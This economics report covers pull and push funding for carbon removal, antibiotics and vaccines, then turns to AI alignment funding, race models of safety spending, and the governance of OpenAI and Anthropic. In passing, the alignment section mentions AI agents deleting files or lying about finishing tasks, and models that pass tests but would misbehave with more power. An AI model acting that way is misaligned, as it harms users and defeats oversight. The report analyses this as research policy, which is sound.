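Frontier commits money in advance to buy tonnes of carbon removal. The pneumococcal AMC offered every company the same price, whereas Snyder describes Frontier as buying from producers each year at whatever price they need, which might be $1,000 a tonne for one, $500 for another and $350 for a third. At those prices, $1.8 billion would pay for between 1.8 million and 5.1 million tonnes. The world emits about 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, so the purchases can matter only if they help companies make removal much cheaper.

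Snyder suggests promising instead to buy a much larger quantity in ten years, but at only $50 a tonne. The same $1.8 billion would then pay for 36 million tonnes, and donors would pay nothing if no company reached that price. Frontier's approach gives young companies revenue while they learn, but it risks supporting methods that will always be expensive. A distant $50 offer avoids that risk, but a small company would have to survive for a decade before earning anything from it. Large oil companies could wait more easily, and Snyder would not mind if they won.

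Carbon removal is in one respect easier to buy than a vaccine. Each tonne removed benefits the climate equally, whoever removes it, so buyers don't need a co-payment to show that anyone wants the product. They do need a reliable way to check that the carbon has been removed from the atmosphere and will stay out. The size of Frontier's commitment is not evidence of either, and the tonnes suppliers deliver will be a better measure of its success.

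### A list of new commitments and a bank to run them

Kremer, Glennerster and Snyder founded the Market Shaping Accelerator at the University of Chicago partly because they feared that AMCs had lost momentum. By August 2026 it had designed pull funding worth $10 billion to $12 billion, which the Center for Global Development set out for donors made rich by the AI boom:

| Target | Size | Estimated value | Status |
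|---|---|---|---|
| Antiviral drugs that work against many viruses | $3.5bn | Over $1,000 of benefit per dollar | Designed |
| COVID-19 vaccine that works against all variants | $4.7bn–$6.4bn | Over $100 per dollar | Designed |
| Existing generic drugs for common US diseases | $1bn per drug and disease | Saves money | Designed |
| Vaccine to reduce methane from livestock | $700m | Over $12 per dollar | Designed |
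| Test for sepsis in newborns | $60m | $39 per DALY | Raising money |
| Existing drugs for neglected diseases | $30m–$50m per drug and disease | Varies | Designed |
| Sensors for safe drinking water | $12m | Under $200 per DALY | Raising money |

The article's author directs the accelerator and is asking for money. The estimates use different methods, so the rows are not comparable. More than 80% of the total is for the antivirals and the COVID-19 vaccine. The two projects already raising money need about $72 million together, less than 1% of the total. The accelerator had not tried to raise money for the antivirals because it thought $3.5 billion was too much to ask for.

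The Center for Global Development also proposes a permanent "AMC bank" that would write standard contracts, hold donors' money, arrange independent checks on results and pay the winners. Development banks could host some AMCs, as the World Bank did, but many AMCs are too small to justify their own trust fund or have nothing to do with development. With a shared bank, each new AMC would not need its own institution.

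A bank could also make better use of donors' money, because most promises for distant targets will never have to be paid. Suppose it backed ten commitments of $1 billion, each with an independent one-in-five chance of success. It would expect to pay out $2 billion, and with $4 billion in hand it would have a 97% chance of paying every winner in full. Companies might not accept a 3% risk of a shortfall, so a government or a large foundation would have to guarantee to cover it. The Center for Global Development has not settled who would host the bank.

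## Antibiotics and epidemic vaccines, where one kind of funding was not enough

Antibiotic developers have received generous push funding, but they have little to gain from finishing a drug, and several went bankrupt soon after regulators approved theirs. Epidemic vaccine developers had much the same problem until 2020, when the US government paid for research, factories and finished doses all at once.

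### Why a new antibiotic sells so little

The more people use an antibiotic, the sooner bacteria become resistant to it. Doctors therefore save a new one for infections that older drugs can't treat, so the company sells very little of it while the patent lasts. Patients also take antibiotics for days, whereas someone with arthritis may take a drug for decades. A London School of Economics study cited by MedCity News estimated that the net present value of a new drug (its expected income minus its costs, in today's money) was $1 billion for an arthritis drug and minus $50 million for an antibiotic.

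American hospitals have a financial reason to prefer older antibiotics. Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, pays a hospital a lump sum for a patient's stay, including drugs. In 2019 the new antibiotic plazomicin cost $945 a day, while colistin, an old alternative, cost $56. Over five days, a hospital that chose plazomicin spent about $4,400 more. Medicare offered a supplement for some new drugs, but it did not cover the full difference.

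### How Achaogen went bankrupt with an approved drug

Achaogen, a small American company, spent 15 years developing the antibiotic plazomicin. *Novel insights from financial analysis of the failure to commercialise plazomicin* (Wells, Nguyen and Harbarth) traces the drug's funding through the company's accounts. Achaogen raised $770 million, 26% of it from government grants, 3% from charities and 71% from investors. Most of the public money came from American biosecurity agencies, including the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which funds medicines for emergencies. The grants paid for much of the clinical testing, but only investors would pay for the launch.

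The FDA approved plazomicin in June 2018, but only for complicated urinary tract infections in patients with few or no alternatives. Achaogen had also wanted approval for other infections caused by carbapenem-resistant Enterobacterales (CRE), bacteria that survive some of the strongest antibiotics. Such infections are rare in the United States, which limited sales and kept the company from finding enough patients for a trial.

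Achaogen sold $0.8 million of plazomicin in 2018, or about 160 courses at the launch price of $4,955. An analyst had forecast American revenue of $63 million, assuming a price nearly twice as high. The company also had to pay for sales staff, manufacturing and further studies that the FDA required. Wells and colleagues estimate that operations alone cost more than $60 million a year. Achaogen's cash fell from $145 million to $31 million during 2018, and its bank blocked access to $25 million. The company filed for bankruptcy in April 2019.

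Two buyers paid about $9 million for the rights to plazomicin, just over 1% of what Achaogen had raised. One of them, the Indian company Cipla, later withdrew its application to sell the drug in Europe because it saw little prospect of profit. Plazomicin had qualified for five extra years without generic competition under a 2012 law Congress passed to help antibiotic developers, but this protection was worth little because the drug had hardly any customers.

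Some critics think plazomicin's poor sales reflected its limited medical value. Its main trial showed only that it was about as good as standard treatment, and doctors had to monitor patients' blood because the drug can damage the kidneys and hearing. Wells and colleagues reply that plazomicin showed promise against CRE in the small second trial, and that other new antibiotics have also sold badly.

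The sales of plazomicin's competitors support the view that the market for new antibiotics is weak. CIDRAP's *Papers highlight challenges, solutions in developing antibiotics* (2019) gives estimated sales of $92.7 million for ceftazidime-avibactam and $7.9 million for meropenem-vaborbactam over the 12 months to January 2019. By one estimate, a new antibiotic needs about $35 million a year for ten years to break even, before its investors get anything back. Between 2010 and about 2020, every small company that took an antibiotic through FDA approval went bankrupt or lost money for its investors. Plazomicin may have been a weak product, but it is unlikely that all the others were.

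Drugs for infections can still attract commercial money. In December 2026 the Japanese company Shionogi offered $800 million upfront for F2G, a small British developer, according to pharmaphorum's *UK's F2G to be bought by Shionogi for up to $1.55bn* (2026). But F2G's experimental drug treats fungal infections, for which doctors have far fewer cheap alternatives than for bacterial ones.

Push funders have continued to support antibiotics. CARB-X, a non-profit based at Boston University, funds early development. It gave Achaogen $1.3 million for a different antibiotic before the company went bankrupt. In November 2026 it announced another $60 million over four years from the Novo Nordisk Foundation (CARB-X, 2026). That would be about a thirteenth of what Achaogen alone raised, so CARB-X can start many projects but not take them to market.

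GARDP works on later stages of drug development. It and the company Innoviva tested zoliflodacin, a single-dose treatment for gonorrhoea, in 930 people, and the FDA approved the drug in December 2025. GARDP holds the rights in most poorer countries, so the drug's availability there does not depend on Innoviva making a profit. GARDP also recently agreed to explore sharing resources with DNDi and MMV.

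### Paying for an antibiotic to be available

After Achaogen's bankruptcy, advocates called for a reward of about $1 billion for each important new antibiotic, according to CIDRAP's *Achaogen bankruptcy raises worry over antibiotic pipeline* (2019). Such a reward would have kept Achaogen solvent for years. But a company that has collected its reward has little reason to keep supplying an unprofitable drug. Wells and colleagues warn that one-off payments could therefore produce approved antibiotics that patients can't get.

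A subscription payment is a fixed yearly fee that the health service pays for access to the drug, however much doctors use it. If the fee is £10 million, the company earns £10 million whether 500 patients need the drug or 5,000, so it gains nothing by encouraging doctors to use the drug unnecessarily.

The National Health Service (NHS) in England tried paying up to £10 million a year for each of two antibiotics, cefiderocol and ceftazidime-avibactam. The first term of its contract with Shionogi, which makes cefiderocol, ran from July 2022 to June 2025. National Health Executive's *NHS set to expand pioneering pharma agreement* reported plans to raise the maximum to £20 million.

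Under the expanded scheme, a company must first show that its drug works against bacteria on WHO's priority list. It must also guarantee supply, meet environmental standards in its factories and stop tying sales staff's pay to antibiotic sales. A panel convened by the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which assesses treatments for the NHS, then scores the evidence. NHS England's *Antimicrobial products subscription model* sets four fees:

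| Share of maximum score | Category | Yearly fee in England |
|---|---|---|
| 80% or more | Breakthrough | £20m |
| 70–79% | Critical | £15m |
| 60–69% | Priority | £10m |
| 50–59% | Important | £5m |

The bands are easy to administer, but a small difference in judgement can lower a drug's score from 80% to 79%, which reduces its earnings by £15 million over the first three years.

The top fee would bring in £200 million over ten years, or about $260 million at $1.30 to the pound. That is roughly three-quarters of the $350 million needed to break even before repaying investors. It is generous for a country with less than 1% of the world's population, but a company would still need payments from several other countries to recover its research costs.

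NHS England calls the pilot a success, and *Antimicrobial resistance* (2025), a report by parliament's Public Accounts Committee, describes the model as "world-leading". The pilot showed that the NHS could settle on a price that companies would accept. But it could not show whether subscriptions lead companies to start new research, because companies had already developed both drugs.

The contracts may also be too uncertain to do that. They last three years, and the NHS can extend them to up to 15. It can also move a drug to a lower band, end a contract if the drug loses value, and revise the fees before each tender. These rules protect taxpayers from paying for obsolete drugs. But a company starting research today, perhaps ten years from approval, has no binding promise of any fee. An AMC, by contrast, fixes the reward before the company invests.

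The NHS opened the expanded scheme to bids in August 2024, with a budget of £100 million a year (*Expanded 'subscription model' for new antibiotics to be funded with £100m*, The Pharmaceutical Journal). NHS England said in its tender that contracts would begin on 1 April 2026, but they will now start in 2027 (Marshall, 2026, *Antimicrobial subscription model to start in 2027*). A company spending as fast as Achaogen did would need at least another $45 million to survive the delay.

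In the United States, the PASTEUR Act would create much larger subscriptions. The version introduced in 2023 offered between $750 million and $3 billion per drug over up to ten years, from a total budget of $6 billion. Federal taxpayers would pay, and patients on federal insurance programmes would get the drugs. Members of Congress first introduced the bill in 2020, but it had not become law by early 2024.

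### Vouchers that move the cost elsewhere

The European Union (EU) has adopted two incentives, and Euronews' *European Parliament approves new EU medicines rules. What happens next?* (2026) reported the final vote on 25 November 2026. The first is a subscription scheme that member states can choose to join. The second is a transferable exclusivity voucher, which gives the developer of a priority antibiotic extra protection from generic competition for a different medicine. The developer can use the voucher on one of its own products or sell it to another company.

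Unlike extra exclusivity for plazomicin, the voucher is valuable because its owner can use it on a medicine with many customers. Governments don't have to budget for it, but health systems still pay. Suppose a medicine costs them €400 million a year and generics would halve that. A one-year delay to generics would then cost them €200 million. The medicine's owner might pay the antibiotic developer €150 million for the voucher and keep the rest. Patients with an unrelated disease may also wait longer for an affordable drug.

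The voucher rewards a company for developing an antibiotic, while the subscription would pay it to keep the drug available. In the German Center for Infection Research's *EU pharmaceutical reform adopted* (2026), a German antibiotic network calls the two complementary and urges Germany to join the subscription. Neither had paid for an antibiotic by early December 2026. The voucher is more certain to operate because the subscription depends on enough governments volunteering money.

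The United States has used a cheaper kind of voucher since 2007. A company that wins approval for a drug against certain neglected tropical diseases receives a priority review voucher, which entitles it to an FDA review of another drug in about six months instead of ten. Congress later added vouchers for rare childhood diseases and for defences against biological and other threats, but the programme for threats expired in 2023.

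Priority review vouchers cost the treasury little, because the company that uses one pays the FDA an extra fee. Patients may also benefit from getting that company's drug sooner. But insurers start paying for it sooner too, and the FDA's staff have to hurry a review that may not be medically urgent. Companies sold vouchers for between $67 million and $350 million up to 2019. Prices fell to around $100 million as the FDA issued more, so each new voucher reduces the reward for the next developer.

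There is little evidence that these vouchers have drawn in much new research. Hwang, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), writing in *Health Affairs*, found that the childhood-disease programme had not increased the number of drugs entering clinical trials, though drugs moved from phase 1 to phase 2 faster. The US Government Accountability Office interviewed seven drug developers for a 2020 report, and all said vouchers had influenced their decisions, but only one called them pivotal. These companies also had reason to praise the vouchers because they could benefit from them.

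The tropical disease programme could also reward companies for research they had already finished. Novartis received the first voucher in 2009 for Coartem, a malaria drug that other countries had been using for years. The prospect of a voucher may have persuaded Novartis to apply for American approval, but it could not have prompted the original research.

### Vaccines for outbreaks that may never come

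A company with a new antibiotic can expect some patients every year, but a vaccine against Ebola or Lassa fever may have no customers until an outbreak begins. *Financing Vaccines for Global Health Security* (2020) analysed a portfolio of such vaccines and found that investors should expect to lose money. During the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014, scientists had promising vaccines that had never been through large trials, partly because nobody had a commercial reason to pay for the trials.

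In 2017 Norway, India, the World Economic Forum and two charities, the Wellcome Trust and the Gates Foundation, launched the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI). CEPI gives companies and universities grants to develop vaccines before an outbreak. In return, it asks them to agree to conditions on access, such as affordable prices and supply for the people most at risk. Some contracts let CEPI transfer the project to another manufacturer if the developer fails to deliver.

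CEPI could not always get the conditions it wanted. Its first access policy included detailed rules, but companies objected, and in 2018 CEPI adopted a shorter policy that left more to negotiation. MSF called this a step backwards. A funder also has less influence when others pay much more. CEPI gave Moderna only about $1 million for early work on its COVID-19 vaccine, while the US government had committed nearly $2.5 billion by August 2020.

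Grants also don't pay for a stockpile. Gavi paid Merck $178 million to stockpile 500,000 doses of its Ebola vaccine, or $356 a dose. The vaccine doesn't work against the Sudan species of the virus. When that species caused an outbreak in Uganda in 2022, candidate vaccines existed, but no one had stockpiled them for a quick trial.

### How many companies to pay

Snyder, Hoyt and Gouglas (2022), in *An Optimal Mechanism to Fund the Development of Vaccines Against Emerging Epidemics*, worked out how to pay for the last stages of vaccine development. They assume that push funding has already taken several vaccines to phase 3. Companies know their own costs much better than the funder does and have reason to exaggerate them, so the funder cannot simply keep reimbursing those costs. CEPI's survey of manufacturers suggests that a final trial and a moderate stockpile cost $242 million on average,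 with a standard deviation of $120 million.

The economists therefore propose an auction. Each company states the payment it needs, and the funder selects the lowest bidders. The funder promises every winner the same amount, set by the lowest losing bid, and pays only if the winner's vaccine works. A company has no reason to inflate its bid, because the bid affects whether it wins but not how much it receives. The funder also sets a maximum price in case the lowest losing bid is very high.

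The number of winners depends on how much each additional company improves the odds. If a vaccine is worth *b* and each company has a chance *s* of success, adding company number *w* is worth

$$s(1-s)^{w-1}b$$

because it makes a difference only if all the others fail. In the paper's example, the vaccine is worth $3 billion, each company has an even chance, and five companies bid $100 million, $150 million, $275 million, $330 million and $450 million. The first company adds $1.5 billion of expected benefit, the second $750 million and the third $375 million.

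The funder selects two companies and promises each $550 million if it succeeds, an expected payment of $275 million per company. A third company would add $375 million in benefit, more than its own cost of $275 million. But the lowest losing bid would then be $330 million, and the funder would have to pay all three companies at that rate. Its expected bill would rise from $550 million to $990 million, and that $440 million increase is more than the third company's benefit.

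The economists ran a million simulations for each set of assumptions, with five companies and even odds of success:

| Value of a vaccine | Average number of winners | Chance that at least one succeeds | Average payment for a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500m | 0.9 | 44% | $317m |
| $3bn | 2.6 | 82% | $478m |
| Trillions of dollars, as with COVID-19 | 4.9 | About 97% | $39.6bn |

The chance of success in the last row is calculated from the number of winners. The payment in that row is much larger partly because it covers 750 million doses.

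Choosing the number of winners in advance can be expensive. Always selecting four companies would lose the funder an average of $610 million on a vaccine worth $500 million. Selecting only one company for a vaccine worth $3 billion would leave the funder with 44% of the vaccine's value after costs, compared with 65% under the auction.

The paper gives total spending in the pandemic case as $2.6 trillion, but this appears to be the net benefit. If about half of 4.9 companies succeed and each receives $39.6 billion, the funder spends roughly $97 billion. That is still about $53 a dose, because the funder pays every company enough to attract the most expensive one. Snyder told Statecraft that a funder shouldn't worry much about paying $31 instead of $30 for a vaccine course worth roughly $6,000. But the US government paid much less than $53 a dose for its first COVID-19 vaccines by negotiating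 with each company.

### Operation Warp Speed

The US government announced Operation Warp Speed in May 2020, and Snyder and colleagues estimate that it spent $18 billion on six vaccine candidates. It backed two vaccines from each of three technologies, so that a flaw in one technology would not make the whole programme fail. *Investing in Pandemic Prevention, Preparedness, and Response* (Sharma et al.) also lists this variety among the lessons of the pandemic. The table shows the main commitments the government announced between March and August 2020.

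| Developer | Technology | Main early commitments | First US authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer and BioNTech | mRNA | $1.95bn for 100m doses | December 2020 |
| Moderna | mRNA | $955m for development, $1.5bn for 100m doses | December 2020 |
| Johnson & Johnson | Viral vector | $456m for development, $1bn for 100m doses | February 2021 |
| AstraZeneca and Oxford | Viral vector | Up to $1.2bn for development and 300m doses | None |
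| Novavax | Protein | $1.6bn for development and 100m doses | July 2022 |
| Sanofi and GSK | Protein | Up to $2.1bn for development and 100m doses | None |

Pfizer received no American money for research, although its German partner, BioNTech, received a grant from Germany. Pfizer could pay for its own trials and factories, and the order for 100 million doses gave it a reason to do so. Moderna had never brought a product to market and needed money for a 30,000-person trial long before it could sell a dose, so a purchase order alone would probably not have been enough.

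The government also paid companies to start manufacturing before the trial results arrived. If a vaccine failed, the government would have paid for useless doses, but if it worked, people could receive it immediately. As part of this effort, the government reserved space at a Baltimore factory run by Emergent BioSolutions, where a mix-up ruined up to 15 million doses' worth of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine in early 2021.

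The United States had two authorised vaccines within seven months of the announcement. The programme was only partly responsible, because scientists had worked on mRNA and coronaviruses for years, and rich countries would have bought a successful vaccine anyway. Its clearest contribution was to run trials and manufacturing at the same time instead of one after the other. Athey and other economists had recommended a much larger programme, with $70 billion for 15 to 20 candidates. Nobody knew in May 2020 that the first candidates would work, and $18 billion looks sufficient now only because two of them succeeded early.

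### Why COVAX delivered late

Gavi, CEPI and WHO set up COVAX so that countries could buy COVID-19 vaccines together. Hoyt, one of the economists behind the auction, warned in DH Geisel Giving that countries bidding against one another could drive up the price by a factor of 13. Its founders hoped that rich countries would buy through COVAX, but most of them also signed their own contracts with manufacturers.

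Gavi launched the COVAX AMC in June 2020 to pay for vaccines in 92 poorer countries. Within COVAX, CEPI paid for research and manufacturing (push funding), and Gavi ordered doses in advance (pull funding). The Gates Foundation provided $300 million so that the Serum Institute of India could start production early, in return for up to 200 million doses at no more than $3 each.

COVAX planned to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but did not reach one billion until January 2022. Ghana received the first free doses on 24 February 2021, 11 weeks after Britain began vaccinating. When COVAX closed at the end of 2023, it had delivered nearly two billion doses to 146 countries and territories. Gavi estimates that these prevented at least 2.7 million deaths in poorer countries.

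Donors funded the COVAX AMC too late for it to secure early doses. They had pledged about $2.4 billion by the end of 2020 and $9.6 billion by June 2021. But by December 2020, rich countries with 14% of the world's people had ordered 53% of the most promising vaccines, according to the People's Vaccine Alliance, a campaign group. Manufacturers couldn't expand production quickly enough to supply everyone at once, so buyers who paid later mostly got their doses later.

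COVAX also relied heavily on the Serum Institute. In March 2021, the Indian government restricted vaccine exports as infections rose in the country. COVAX had received 28 million doses from the institute and was expecting up to 90 million more by the end of April, but exports to COVAX did not resume until November. The contract and the agreed price did little to help COVAX get doses while the government was blocking shipments.

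Paying in advance was also risky. Gavi paid Novavax almost $700 million towards an order of 350 million doses, but the vaccine came late and the two disputed the order. In 2024 Novavax agreed to return $75 million immediately and to provide up to $400 million more in cash or vaccines over the following years.

### When each combination worked

Pull funding worked best once a product had a reasonable chance of success. If that chance is only 5%, a company with average costs must expect to be paid $4.8 billion for a successful vaccine to break even, which is too much if the vaccine is worth $3 billion. At those odds, the auction in simulations by Snyder and colleagues hardly ever selected a company. Grants have to pay for the earlier work, as they did for plazomicin and for the research behind COVID-19 vaccines.

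The developer must also be able to survive until the reward arrives, which Pfizer could do but Moderna and Achaogen could not. Milestone payments can help smaller companies if the funder can define useful intermediate steps. Clancy and colleagues describe how NASA withdrew a contract from a single company, then opened a competition to supply the International Space Station and paid fixed sums for each development milestone. This let newer companies such as SpaceX take part without financing the whole project themselves.

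The right way to pay for a finished product depends on how people will use it. Hospitals need a reserve antibiotic to remain available for years, so a yearly fee suits it better than a prize. A pandemic vaccine needs large orders before the trials finish, because a few months' delay does far more harm than wasting some doses. Funders buying for several countries also need factories in more than one of them, so that a single government can't stop the whole supply.

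## Who pays for alignment research now and what influence comes with the money

Almost all funding for alignment research is push funding. AI companies pay for their own teams, and a few wealthy donors give grants to researchers elsewhere. Governments play a much smaller part than they do in neglected-disease research.

### Where the money comes from

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November, is the most complete account of the grants. Manifund is itself a small funder, and many of the bulletin's figures are guesses from public information. The figures cover all of AI safety, including policy work and training as well as alignment research.

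| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | What the 2026 figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | Its allocation for all catastrophic risks |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | A guess that includes defence against biological and cyber threats |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | A target for money it directs, mostly for other donors |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | The most it plans to give to all its causes |
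| Astralis Foundation | – | $100m | A target, mainly for work in Asia and Europe |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Grants recommended, mostly on AI |
| Seven smaller funders | $32m | $138m | Mixed |

The columns add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. The second total counts some money twice, because several of these funders give to one another. A narrower public estimate puts donations to AI safety non-profits at about $1.6 billion in 2026, three-quarters of it from Coefficient.

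Coefficient, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, gets most of its money from the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Its $1 billion is an allocation. By October it had published $287 million of relevant grants for 2026 and announced about $240 million more that were not in its database. Only part of this money goes to alignment research. In 2025, Coefficient's technical safety grants totaled just over $140 million, about a third of the $409 million in the table.

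The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that oversees OpenAI, said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience". By November it had not published a list of the grants, so outsiders couldn't tell how much would go to alignment. Some of its other grants have little to do with alignment, such as the $50 million it gave to 163 community groups in October (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026).

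Government grants look small by comparison. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation run AI Forge, which offers universities about $1.5 million per project. The British government's Alignment Project has a little over £27 million, some of it from companies and charities. Companies also give computing power. Nvidia promised British researchers an amount it valued at $250 million over five years. Such a gift may cost the company much less than its stated value.

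There is no comparable total for the AI companies' own alignment teams, although they probably spend more than many of these donors. Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* notes that leading AI companies do most of the safety research on the largest models. Even a small share of their budgets would be a lot of money. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner 2026) reports that in the year from 30 September 2026 Anthropic has to pay $70.7 billion under its contracts, nearly all of which are for computing and infrastructure. One per cent of that would be $707 million, more than all the donors in the table gave in 2025.

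### Why competition could squeeze out safety

The companies that control much of the research also compete with one another, and economists have studied how this affects their spending on safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each company divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but slows the company down. The winner gains an enormous prize, but a catastrophe harms every company, whichever one causes it.

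A company that slows down reduces its chance of winning, while its rivals get much of the benefit of the lower risk. With more rivals, each company therefore puts a larger share of its resources into speed. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that splitting the same total resources among more companies makes AGI arrive sooner and makes it more dangerous.

A much simpler version, with invented numbers, behaves in the same way. Suppose *n* identical companies each spend a share *x* of their resources on speed. A company's chance of winning equals its share of all spending on speed, and the chance that the winner causes a catastrophe is the share *x* that it spent on speed. If a safe win is worth *V* and a catastrophe costs every company *D*, the companies settle on

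$$x=\frac{n-1}{2n-1+nD/V}$$

The table uses a prize of $100 billion and a loss of $50 billion.

| Companies | Share spent on speed (also the chance of catastrophe) | Expected result for each company |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | $25bn gain |
| 3 | 31% | $7.7bn gain |
| 4 | 33% | Breaks even |
| 5 | 35% | $4.3bn loss |
| 10 | 38% | $12.5bn loss |

With five companies, each expects to lose by racing but would expect to lose more by dropping out. If one quit, the other four would carry on, with a 33% chance of catastrophe, and the company that quit would expect to lose $16.7 billion with no chance of the prize. If all five could bind themselves to spend only 10% on speed, each would expect to gain $13 billion, but any one of them could expect to gain even more by breaking the agreement.

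The full model also has a critical number of companies, above which they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. This could explain why some executives warn about AI and ask for regulation but still invest billions in AI. Bueno de Mesquita makes this point in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. A rule that slows every company hurts each one much less than slowing down alone would.

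More resources always bring AGI sooner, but whether they make it more dangerous depends on the same critical number of companies. Below that number, extra resources make AGI safer because companies spend some of them on safety, but above it they make AGI more dangerous. Restricting access to computing could therefore backfire in a market with only a few companies.

Other models give different results for what happens when the danger is great. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two companies race indefinitely if the risk is low, but a high risk rules out an indefinite race. Fudenberg and Koh also found that companies have more trouble holding each other to a slower pace when they can hide their systems' capabilities.

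These results are theoretical, and they depend on the assumption that speed and safety compete for the same resources. They concern how much safety work companies do, but even a company that spent generously on safety could suppress research that embarrassed it.

### A broken promise and a publication delay

OpenAI's Superalignment team is the clearest case of a company under-resourcing its own alignment research. OpenAI set up the team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than humans, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to use over four years. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote that his group had been struggling to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Unnamed sources told Fortune magazine that month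 that the team had never come close to receiving its 20%, and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests.

Most of this evidence comes from people who had fallen out with the company, and OpenAI never said how quickly it would hand over the 20%. But nobody outside OpenAI could enforce the promise, which is also the flaw in a donor's vague promise to buy a vaccine. Computing power that the team didn't use was also valuable to the product teams, so the company had a reason to change its mind once it was short of chips.

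The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months. A former researcher said the company had also become wary of papers that made its Gemini model look less capable or less safe than rivals' models. A person close to the company denied that it blocked papers about security weaknesses. A delay can give engineers time to fix a flaw before criminals learn of it, but a paper held for six months may describe the weaknesses of a model that customers have already replaced.

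These cases show that companies sometimes withhold computing power or delay results for commercial reasons. The evidence of funders' influence is much stronger in medicine, where researchers have compared the conclusions of many company-funded and independent studies. It is still unclear whether alignment papers from AI companies reach more favourable conclusions than independent ones.

### What companies can do that outsiders can't

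Companies also have advantages that outside researchers can't get with money alone. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that the leading companies are uniquely placed to do research that needs the newest models and a lot of computing power. Outsiders can usually send questions to a finished commercial model, but a company's own researchers can also study the model during training, change how it learns and see whether that removes a fault.

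They also have commercial reasons to do this. Customers won't trust an AI agent with their accounts if it deletes files or lies about finishing a task. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI systems on people's judgements of their behaviour, partly as a contribution to safety. OpenAI later used the method to make ChatGPT helpful enough to attract millions of users. The same research improved both safety and sales, a possibility the competition model leaves out.

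Companies have the strongest incentive to fund research on faults that customers notice. A model that behaves well in every test but would behave badly with much more power doesn't lose its maker any sales today. Schmidt Sciences similarly argues that companies have less reason to fund basic safety research when its benefits are widely shared or far off.

OpenAI accepts part of this argument. It says companies have no particular advantage in many kinds of useful research, and outsiders should develop theories that may matter if today's methods stop working. It gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project for this purpose and says the grant does not influence which projects the fund selects. That separation seems sensible, since the money is about a fifth of the fund.

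### Boards designed to resist investors

OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to take investors' money without giving investors control. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary, controlled by the non-profit's board, that capped investors' returns. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered them jobs, and Altman was back within five days. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but standing by that decision might have left the non-profit controlling a company with almost no staff.

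In October 2025, after negotiations with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The change removed the cap on returns. The non-profit parent, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. The foundation's safety committee can block a model's release.

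The Foundation is therefore both a supervisor and a very large shareholder. Its stake was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026). If stopping a release cut OpenAI's value by 10%, the Foundation would lose almost $17 billion, or 67 times what Manifund expects it to give to AI safety this year. The agreement with the attorneys general may also change. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) said he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked to modify it to help sell shares to the public.

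Anthropic, a public benefit corporation from the start, created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the Trust was to elect one of five directors at first and eventually three. The Trust now elects four of seven. The trustees choose their own successors, so investors can't appoint allies to it.

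Critics doubted from early on that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could resist investors. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that shareholders could apparently overrule or change it, and that Anthropic had not published the details. Fortune reported in June 2026 that a large enough majority of investors could still overrule or change the Trust.

Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026 at $83 a share, and estimates that it kept about $117 billion of the proceeds. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before the sale, sets out how it divides votes from ownership:

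| Who holds the shares | Votes at general meetings | Directors elected | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Four of seven | None |
| Company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% | Three of seven, with ordinary shareholders | None from these votes |
| Ordinary shareholders | 49.9% | Three of seven, with the co-founders | Yes |
| Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None | None | Yes |

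Anthropic's co-founders can choose the three other directors even if every ordinary shareholder disagrees. Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company but have no vote on general matters. Anthropic is therefore much better protected from outside investors than an ordinary company.

The Trust has less protection from the people who run Anthropic. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the filing that the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust. Mowshowitz also thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. Founders may protect the mission better than investors would, and Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. But that wealth is mostly Anthropic shares, so they also gain from the company's growth.

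Neither structure removes the pressure to sell. Anthropic must pay its $70.7 billion of bills no matter who elects the board, and it has to keep customers who could switch to a rival. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic would slow its most advanced work only as part of an industry-wide effort, which is how a company in the competition model would behave.

### Independent donors with AI shares

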